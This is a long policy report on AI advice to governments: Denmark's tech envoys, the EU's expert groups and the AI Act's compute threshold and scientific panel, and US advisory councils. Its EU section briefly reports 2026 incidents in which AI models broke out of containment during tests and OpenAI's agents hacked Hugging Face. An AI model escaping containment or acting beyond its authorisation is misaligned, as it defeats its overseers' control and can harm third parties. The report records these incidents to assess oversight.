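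Part of the trouble was that nobody had done this before. Centuries of custom and a treaty settle what an ambassador may ask of a host state and whom the host must receive, but they place no such obligations on companies. Klynge told the Internet Health Report that his mission was "an embassy startup" and that the two sides had no shared understanding of what an embassy was for.

The missing meetings probably mattered more for Danish prestige than for technical advice. A chief executive usually prepares a message before meeting an ambassador, so an engineer or a recent former employee may be a better source on what the next model can do. Outsiders cannot tell how many such people Klynge's team knew.

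He left at the beginning of 2020, ScandAsia reported, and joined Microsoft to run its relations with European governments. Microsoft was one of the companies Samuelsen had named when he created the post.

### The office since 2020

Denmark introduced Klynge's successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, that August. She was 33 and came from the World Economic Forum. She had worked there on bringing technology companies, governments and civil society together, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Meet the Ambassador*. The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* reported that Kofod called for a new strategy at the same time.

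Under her, the office worked more on building coalitions of governments. Klynge had already argued, in an interview with VentureBeat (2019), that small nations must unite to withstand companies like Facebook and Google. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* now describes two kinds of work: talking directly to companies, and influencing technology policy through the EU, NATO, the United Nations and other governments. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its yearly retreat. The early team also had people in Beijing, but the ministry now mentions only Copenhagen and Silicon Valley.

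Engtoft Meldgaard left in August 2026, after six years, to become commercial director of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that develops light-based components for quantum computers. Computerworld interviewed her three weeks into the job for *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026). The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' organisation chart of 21 August 2026 listed Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head of Techplomacy.

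The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Job Opening*, a recruitment notice for an adviser in Palo Alto, California, gives the best public description of the office's daily work. Applications closed on 14 September 2026. The adviser follows online platforms, large cloud companies and AI, builds relationships with companies, policymakers and experts, and helps arrange visits by ministers. The adviser also sends analysis and diplomatic cables to the foreign ministry and other interested Danish bodies. Applicants need three years of relevant experience in government, research or the technology sector, and must pass a Danish security clearance.

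The notice lists the ability to translate technical matters into clear analysis, but not a technical degree or experience testing AI models. That is a sensible way to hire a diplomat, but it means the office depends on other people's accounts of what a model can do. A safety institute with access to a model can test whether a company's claim about it is true, while an embassy can mostly just report the claim and who doubts it.

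### Three jobs in one title

People expect tech envoys to do at least three different things, and success at one can get in the way of another.

| Job | A good result | Why a company might cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering technical information | Ministers learn early what new models can do | To influence what officials believe |
| Representing national interests | A company changes a practice, or prepares for a new law | To avoid something stricter |
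| Attracting investment | A company builds a data centre or laboratory in the country | Land, electricity, permits and a friendly government |

While a company is choosing a country for a data centre, an envoy might learn that its new model helps inexperienced hackers. An investment official would want to keep the conversation pleasant. Someone responsible for national interests might complain, and someone gathering information would ask more questions without complaining. Access to models can itself become a subject of diplomatic dispute, as British access to US models did in 2026.

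Invest in Denmark, the agency that courts foreign companies, is in a different part of the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs from the tech ambassador, according to the ministry's *Economic Diplomacy*. But the ministry that wanted to stand up to tech companies was also courting them. A week before Samuelsen's announcement, Facebook had said that it would build a data centre in Odense, and the ministry credited three years of its own behind-the-scenes work, according to a news report that St. Cloud State University's *digital ambassador* (2017) reproduces.

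### Australia, France, the UK and the EU

Whether Denmark had the first tech ambassador depends on how the term is defined. Tobias Feakin became Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs in January 2017, months before Klynge took up his post. A comparison on the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's site described Feakin's job as mainly cyber security, along with censorship, internet access and helping neighbouring countries build their defences. It was unclear then how much, if at all, he would deal with Google or Facebook. Australia later added critical technology to the title, which brings AI into the job.

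The Australian design has an advantage for advice about AI hacking, because an ambassador who already works with security agencies can ask them whether a company's alarming claim matches what they see in real attacks. The Danish design puts the envoy closer to the people who build the models, so the envoy may hear sooner about a jump in capabilities.

France named an ambassador for digital affairs within months of Klynge's appointment, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page for *The #DigitalDiplomacy Podcast*. In Britain the idea began with the opposition. Gadd (2017) reported in *Denmark blazes digital ambassador trail* that the Labour Party had promised a digital ambassador in its election manifesto. Labour lost, but a Conservative government created a technology envoy to the United States in 2020 and gave the job to Joe White, an entrepreneur and investor who was also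 consul general in San Francisco. Consuls general promote trade and investment, so the British post combined jobs that Denmark assigns to separate departments.

The EU opened its San Francisco office in September 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, an official who had worked on its new laws for online platforms. Those laws carry large fines, so companies had a reason to meet him. An envoy from a regulator may get meetings more easily than Klynge did, but engineers will probably be more careful about what they say.

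### Did the envoys see the jump coming?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a fair test of whether tech envoys gave early warning, because many governments first learned from it what large language models could do. An envoy could have given such a warning without secret information. OpenAI had published its work on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, three months before Denmark introduced Engtoft Meldgaard. A 2021 cable would have passed easily if it had predicted that the public would be using such a program to write essays and working code within two years.

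Samuelsen did mention AI at the start. In February 2017, WGBH (2017) reported his view that big data, artificial intelligence and internet-connected devices now affected daily life more than most nations did. He was right about the direction, but his statement included no specific capability or date. His broader claim, that governments would have to treat a few companies almost like states, has held up well. But it was a judgment about power in 2017, and a minister couldn't have used it to prepare for a model that writes software.

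By 2019, the security concerns VentureBeat listed for the Danish initiative were cyber security, terrorism and the damage platforms had done to democracy. The list was reasonable for the time, and consisted mostly of harms that had already happened. Later, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* cited recent breakthroughs in AI as proof that Silicon Valley still mattered. This doesn't show foresight either, since the breakthroughs had already happened.

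In its 2026 recruitment notice, the ministry asked for someone to follow AI, AI-generated content, data centres and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It didn't mention AI agents or AI hacking, though the UK's AI Security Institute had by then been measuring models' hacking ability for some time. But one vacancy is weak evidence about a whole office, and a colleague may cover cyber security, which the ministry includes among the topics it works on daily.

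None of this shows that the envoys missed the jump in AI capabilities. In speeches and interviews they mostly explain why their post exists, and they would have sent a real warning home in a diplomatic cable.

Diplomats write cables expecting them to stay secret, often for decades. In 2011, after WikiLeaks published a large collection of US cables, the US ambassador to Mexico resigned over his frank remarks about the Mexican army. There are additional reasons to keep reports on AI companies secret. An employee who describes an unreleased model to a diplomat may be breaking a contract, and if the company is publicly traded, the information could move its share price. Academics who study tech diplomacy can't read these reports either, so they rely on interviews, strategy documents and whatever officials let them observe.

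Decades seem too long here, though, because a secret about a model's abilities loses most of its commercial value once the company releases something better, which now takes months. The ministry could publish its AI forecasts after two years, with names and sources removed, so that people could see whether the office had forecast well.

### Did the envoys adopt the industry's view?

The Danish post starts well on the independence questions, because the foreign minister chooses the ambassador and the state pays. Its public tone hasn't been deferential either. *Techplomacy* (2026), the Danish Film Institute's description of a documentary about Engtoft Meldgaard, portrays her as pressing companies and the UN for regulation and accountability.

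Much of what the office learns comes from companies, and its first two permanent ambassadors both left for technology companies. Klynge joined one of the giants he had been sent to deal with. Engtoft Meldgaard went to a small Danish quantum firm, but quantum technology was also among her office's subjects. One of her deputies, Ditte Bjerregaard, who later served as acting ambassador, had concentrated on the government's quantum strategy, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*. Neither ambassador's move shows that anyone slanted advice, but a waiting period before an ambassador may join a company the office dealt with would still be a simple precaution.

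Kwak's idea of cultural capture suggests a subtler risk. A tech ambassador's job is to enter the industry's social circle, and the post rests on the premise that the companies rank with great powers. An ambassador who believes this may find it harder to tell a famous engineer that a forecast is nonsense. Even an official who calls for strict regulation can still accept the companies' account of what AI will do next.

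Defenders of the post can reply that its purpose is to meet companies. An ambassador in Moscow isn't suspected of disloyalty for having dinner with Russian officials, and a government that avoided the companies would know less without becoming more objective. This reply is good but incomplete, because foreign ministries do worry about ambassadors who come to see everything from the host's side. Diplomats call this "localitis", and ministries usually deal with it by rotating ambassadors.

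Søndergaard (2026), in *Udenrigsministeriets rolle i den udenrigspolitiske beslutningsproces*, an article on how the Danish foreign ministry influences policy, writes that staff who rotate out after a few years take knowledge and expertise with them, and that the problem is growing. A newcomer to AI takes a year to learn whose predictions to trust, so a diplomat on a three-year posting has perhaps two useful years. Denmark could rotate the ambassador but keep a few technical staff for longer, preferably in Copenhagen, where they would have fewer personal ties to the tech companies.

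## The EU's expert groups and the general-purpose models its first draft law left out

Small countries like Denmark exercise most of their power over technology companies through EU law, so what officials in Brussels know about AI probably matters more than what any one ambassador learns. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a broad law on AI. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had published GPT-3 almost eleven months earlier. The Commission had spent two years consulting about fifty experts, so a shortage of experts is unlikely to explain the omission.

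### Fifty-two experts, half of them from industry

In March 2018, the European Commission called for applicants to join its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It planned to appoint up to 30 members and said it would not have to follow their conclusions. It appointed 52, and the group first met that June. Officials split it into two working groups, one on ethics and one on policy and investment, according to the Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations that June. It finished with a self-assessment checklist for companies in July 2020, when its mandate ended.

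In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including trade associations. They found only four specialists in ethics. The software company SAP in effect had three representatives: an employee, a trade association and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, defended the group in a written answer to the European Parliament. Breton (2022) gave its final make-up as 23 members from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. He argued that the group needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors because it had to cover research, business and law as well as ethics. That is a fair reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why they needed nearly half the seats. The Commission checked for conflicts of interest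 only among people who applied in a personal capacity, not among those who represented companies.

Some of the industry members knew a great deal about AI. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, for example, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. The group was better placed than any other European advisory body of the time to foresee large language models.

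### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several. Metzinger says that industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. The final version discusses "concerns" and "tensions" for companies to weigh.

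In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He later accused companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging ethical debate to delay laws. Extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* call the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He was not a neutral observer, because he had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group didn't use.

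Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, broadly supported Metzinger's account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, as the main opponent of red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. But industry does not seem to have been responsible for every deletion. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The section became a footnote, which recorded that many members considered such risks unrealistic.

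The red lines fared better once the Commission wrote its law.

| Proposed red line | April 2021 draft |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Ban, for public authorities only |
| Automated identification by facial recognition | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the law, which excluded military AI |

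The group also influenced the structure of the law. Its June 2019 recommendations called for risk-based rules and a survey of existing EU laws, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*, and the 2021 draft was risk-based throughout. But when the Commission set out its plans in a White Paper in February 2020, Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to a summary by Peschl, their main objection was the near absence of ethics.

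### A law about uses

The 2021 draft regulated AI much as EU law regulates toys or lifts. Most of its duties applied to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and border control. A provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, check its data, document how it worked and allow for human oversight. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind.

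A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. If a ten-person company had built a tool for screening job applications on top of GPT-3, the draft would have made that company the provider of a high-risk system. The company would have had to show that the training data were representative and free of errors, even though OpenAI had chosen the data and the company had never seen them. OpenAI would have had no such duty, because it had not put a hiring tool on the market.

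### Did the experts miss it?

The group had some warning of general-purpose models. In February 2019, two months before the guidelines came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. But the group's paper on definitions, published with the guidelines, divided AI into narrow systems, which do one or a few tasks, and general systems, which can do most of what people do. It classed everything then in use as narrow. An official who relied on this division could classify a hiring tool but had no suitable category for GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and write simple code, though it was nowhere near doing most of what people do.

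The deleted section on long-term risks would not have helped much. Metzinger himself thought its scenarios very unlikely, and a warning about conscious machines is not a reason to write rules for a text generator.

GPT-3 appeared only two months before the group's mandate ended. The Commission then spent nine months preparing its draft. It had its own scientists but no standing panel of outside experts on new models. So nobody was asking the group about these models in 2020, when the evidence was much stronger. The published complaints that the Commission ignored its experts are about ethics and red lines, not general-purpose models. Most likely, the experts missed the problem in 2019 and the Commission never asked them again, although internal advice from those nine months could change that conclusion.

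The draft left small firms responsible for data they couldn't inspect. This weakens the argument that omitting general-purpose models was sensible because OpenAI then offered GPT-3 only to approved customers and product law normally regulates uses.

### The repair

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked for the draft law to include rules on general-purpose systems. Slovenia was then chairing the talks in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. That November it proposed that selling such a system should not by itself create any duties. France reversed this in the spring of 2022.

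The Council agreed its text on 6 December 2022. It applied the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, but left the details to a later Commission act. A provider could avoid these duties by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions. In September 2022, OpenAI had argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself.

ChatGPT came out six days before the Council's agreement, too late to influence the text. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) credits the law with anticipating general-purpose models before ChatGPT. That credit belongs to the governments' negotiators, because the Commission's draft left these models out.

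Parliament went further in June 2023 by proposing duties for developers of "foundation models" that would apply however customers used the models. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, document their data and register each model in an EU database. If a model generated text or images, its developer would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

### The campaign of late 2023

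Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text, and in November 2023 the talks nearly failed over these duties. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules.

Their main argument was that the danger comes from how a model is used. A model that drafts poems and sorts job applications is risky only when it sorts applications, so the law should regulate that use. They also argued that compliance costs hurt new companies most. If the paperwork costs €2 million a year, a start-up with €10 million in revenue spends a fifth of it on compliance, while the effect on Google is negligible. And if Europe drove out its own developers, they argued, it would depend on American ones.

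Parliament's negotiators and their supporters replied that only the developer can inspect the training data or fix a flaw in the model, and that one flaw can spread to thousands of products. They argued that without duties for developers, the cost would fall on the small European firms that build on their models. They also doubted that companies would follow a code without penalties.

The argument about uses works for hiring tools, but it is weak for hacking or biological weapons, where the model itself supplies the dangerous ability and the person who misuses it won't file compliance documents. The argument about cost was better, but it supported lighter duties for small developers more than an exemption for everyone.

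The campaign also shows how industry framing can reach a government through people it already trusts. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then advising Mistral and owned shares in it. This doesn't prove that he changed French policy, since ministers had their own reasons to want a national champion. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some members of Parliament who had repeatedly heard arguments for European independence.

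Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The three governments lost on the principle, since the rules are binding and carry fines, but developers of smaller models got much lighter duties. They must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

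### What the compute threshold stands in for

The final Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The lawmakers used training compute as a proxy for what they cared about, a model's "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. In 2023 there were no agreed tests for these capabilities. Training compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

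A common approximation is that training a language model takes *C* = 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model learns from.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Hypothetical mid-sized model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
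| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

So GPT-3, which the first draft overlooked, would still fall well below the threshold.

Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 1.1 × 10^24, and stay below the threshold. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can also be more capable than its own training compute suggests. Conversely, many models will eventually exceed 10^25 operations without being near the frontier.

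Lawmakers anticipated some of this, so a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it. Officials need someone to tell them which models below the threshold deserve attention.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for developers began to apply.

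The panel can include at most three nationals of any country, and at least 80% of members must come from the EU or its partners in the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Ten members come from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The European Commission says most members work in academia, and that they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Panel members Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz had also belonged to the 2018 group.

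Conflict-of-interest rules are much stricter than in 2018. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during that time, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported. Their declarations of interest are public. Past employment doesn't disqualify anyone, and the panel includes Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. This seems a good compromise between independence and inside knowledge.

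The panel may lean towards caution, since several members come from organisations that study or campaign about catastrophic risk. Moës has led The Future Society, a think tank that in November 2026 helped organise an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Members can use evidence they gathered themselves, and the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company.

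The Commission mostly decides what happens next. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, it may demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic risk. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act doesn't oblige it to open an investigation. An alert therefore works mainly by putting a reasoned warning on file that officials would find awkward to explain away if the danger later proved real.

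By 25 November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and a special one. The special meeting, on 9 October, dealt with incidents in which companies lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed to questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, hacking and other risks.

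The Commission's accounts of these meetings mention no qualified alert, but members sign confidentiality declarations, so there may have been an unpublished one. The absence of an alert is also only weak evidence that the panel failed, because the AI Office was already investigating the best-known incidents. Still, the panel cannot claim to have foreseen them. In July, about seven weeks after the panel was appointed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had "learned of it from a corporate blog".

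### The AI Office's own staff

Sixty part-time advisers can't replace technical staff, whom the AI Office has struggled to hire. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 employees but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Applicants also had to be EU citizens and wait months for an answer, and some took other jobs in the meantime.

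By mid-2026 the Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In July The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people. But a late-September *New York Times* article, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the safety unit at about 40, so the 38 were probably the existing team or had not yet arrived. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff.

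The Office also had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Until 2 August 2026 it could only ask companies for access. Since then it has been able to compel them to provide information and access, and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The first test of these powers has exposed another gap. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the escapes of summer 2026 happened during tests. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covered them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was still preparing formal investigations of both companies in early December. Bloomberg's sources, people familiar with the matter, suggested that the incidents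 might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that reading fails, the law will again have left out the source of the danger, this time because lawmakers concentrated on models that companies put on the market.

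## US presidential councils, from the 2016 White House report to today's PCAST

In October 2016, the White House published a forecast, taken from the private sector, of when general AI would arrive. This was four and a half years before the European Commission left general-purpose models out of its draft law.

### "At least decades"

Government officials wrote *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their science policy, but they also drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses. The report defines general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It describes a consensus among private-sector experts that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades", and the council's technology committee agreed. In a cover letter,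 the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence in the next 20 years, or by October 2036.

The evidence for this consensus was thin. The footnote to the claim cites no survey, and it gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, which is too wide a range to call a consensus. It also warns about past optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Early forecasts for machine translation were also too optimistic.

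The footnote's range also left out at least one dissenting forecast. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had published an average estimate of 2028 for human-level AI. Google had since bought DeepMind, so by 2016 Legg was about as central to private-sector AI research as anyone.

On the page before the forecast, the officials wrote that the pace of progress since about 2010 had surprised AI experts. In a popular image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, halving roughly every 17 months. The error rate for people was 5%. Experts who have just underestimated progress may not be the best people to predict how slow it will be.

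Half of the forecast's 20 years have passed. It could still turn out to be correct, since no model clearly matches people on every kind of cognitive task, but the reasoning behind it has already failed. The officials thought it was infeasible to generalise from one narrow solution to broad intelligence because each narrow problem needed its own methods. As of December 2026, the same general-purpose models translate, recognise images, write most of the code at leading AI companies and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Lighthill's rule about general-purpose programs had failed in the same way. An official who still counted on having until 2036 would be taking a big risk.

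The forecast mattered because the officials used it to conclude that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. If that were true, nobody would need a forecast. It was true of some policies, such as research on making AI systems reliable, but less true of paying for government staff who could test frontier models. Suppose such a team had cost $20 million a year for 20 years, or $400 million, and would have prevented $100 billion of harm if general AI arrived in that time. The team would have been worth paying for if the probability of general AI arriving was above 0.4%, and "very unlikely" could easily mean 5%.

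The people most worried about AI didn't object to the report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, called it very promising because it acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. The officials also planned to correct themselves by having their subcommittee on machine learning watch for important technical milestones and by asking companies to tell the government when one was near. Donald Trump won the presidential election four weeks after the report came out, and the political appointees behind the plan left in January.

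### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Senior lawmakers on congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair.

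| Background when appointed | Commissioners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Andrew Moore (Google) | 4 |
| Former head of Google, still advising its parent company | Eric Schmidt | 1 |
| Investment firms | Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies), Gilman Louie | 2 |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark, Jason Matheny | 5 |
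| Former officials | Mignon Clyburn, Katharina McFarland, Robert Work | 3 |

The commission published its final report in March 2021, nine months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The commissioners' list of threats that AI was making worse included AI-generated malware that copies itself and disinformation campaigns that run on their own. So they saw that machine-written code and text would matter to national security, and later events have confirmed this. But they didn't predict when a model would be good at writing either, and their main recommendations were about AI in general, not language models specifically.

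The report set deadlines for the government. It called for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which roughly meant that staff would have basic digital skills and the software to use AI throughout their work. It also called for federal spending on AI research outside defence to start at $2 billion in 2022 and double every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. Actual spending never came close to those amounts. The Pentagon was still getting started in 2025. That July, it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop uses of frontier models.

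The commission set a deadline for the government rather than forecasting what AI would do, so it doesn't earn much credit for foresight by the standard used for the other channels. But 2025 was a good year to choose, because a Pentagon that had met the target would have been far better prepared for 2026 than one that had read the 2016 report and waited.

It is harder to judge how far the commission adopted the industry's framing. Its central message, that the United States could lose to China in AI and must spend heavily on research, chips and computing, suited the commissioners' employers. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the same four companies that had people on the commission, to share a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. But these were also the main American cloud companies, and they would have bid whoever had written the report.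 The commissioners also recommended tighter limits on exports of chipmaking machines to China. American makers of those machines stood to lose sales, and none of them had a seat on the commission.

Schmidt's investments were a more direct problem. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, but his financial disclosures were not public, so readers of the commission's report could not take his interests into account.

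### What the law requires of advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the president or a federal agency. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the committee must be protected from undue influence by special interests or whoever appointed it. Its meetings must normally be open to the public and announced in advance in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. It must keep detailed minutes, and anyone can ask to see the papers it worked from. It may close any part of a meeting that would reveal, for example, classified material or trade secrets.

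Schmidt's commission met in private for more than a year. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for its records and for access to its meetings. The government first argued that the commission was not an agency and so did not have to answer freedom-of-information requests. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December. The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this too in June 2020, and the commission began to hold public meetings the next month. By then it had less than a year left and had already sent Congress two sets of recommendations.

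The balance rule is weaker than the openness rule because judges have disagreed about whether a court can enforce it. It is hard to say, for example, how many academics would balance four technology executives. But a court can still act in an extreme case. In October 2020, a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law, in part because every member came from law enforcement.

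The Act has large gaps. It does not cover a committee made up entirely of federal employees, such as the one behind the 2016 report. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can usually meet in private. Advisers appointed for their own judgment count as special government employees and are subject to conflict-of-interest law. However, their disclosures are usually confidential, and their agencies can grant waivers. Most of those rules do not apply to advisers appointed to represent an industry. The EU's scientific panel has stricter rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

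### Twelve of thirteen

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the president's standing panel of outside science advisers. Every president since George H. W. Bush has had a version of it. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows up to 24 members, all unpaid, and requires the outside members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise". It applies the Advisory Committee Act only "insofar as" the Act may apply. Presidents of both parties have used this wording, partly because of a long-standing doubt about whether Congress can regulate how a president takes advice.

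The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised a council of scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government. Almost nothing then happened in public for 14 months. In February 2026 Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress from North Carolina, complained in a letter that there were no recent public records of the council's work or membership.

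Trump appointed the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, as the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) announced. Grouping them by their main occupation, with job titles from AIP, the American Institute of Physics, and FedScoop, gives this count:

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives and founders | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 9 |
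| Investors | Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg | 3 |
| Academics | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) | 1 |

Only one member could reasonably be classed as an academic, though a few of the others could go in a different row. Ehrsam, for example, co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase before he became an investor.

Ten of the 13 members have money at stake in AI. Eight come from companies that build frontier models (Google and Meta), design chips (Nvidia and AMD), sell servers (Dell), rent out data centres (Oracle) or invest in AI companies (Andreessen's firm). The other two, DeWitte and Mumgaard, run nuclear-power companies that hope to sell electricity to data centres.

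Earlier councils looked very different. In *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, Mervis (2026) noted that two-thirds of the 30 members of President Biden's council belonged to the National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific bodies. The council also had members from industry. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) lists Horvitz of Microsoft and Su, the only person on both Biden's council and Trump's, alongside the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Saul Perlmutter. Biden's council livestreamed its public meetings and accepted written comments from anyone at any time, but it limited oral public comment to ten minutes, with two minutes per speaker.

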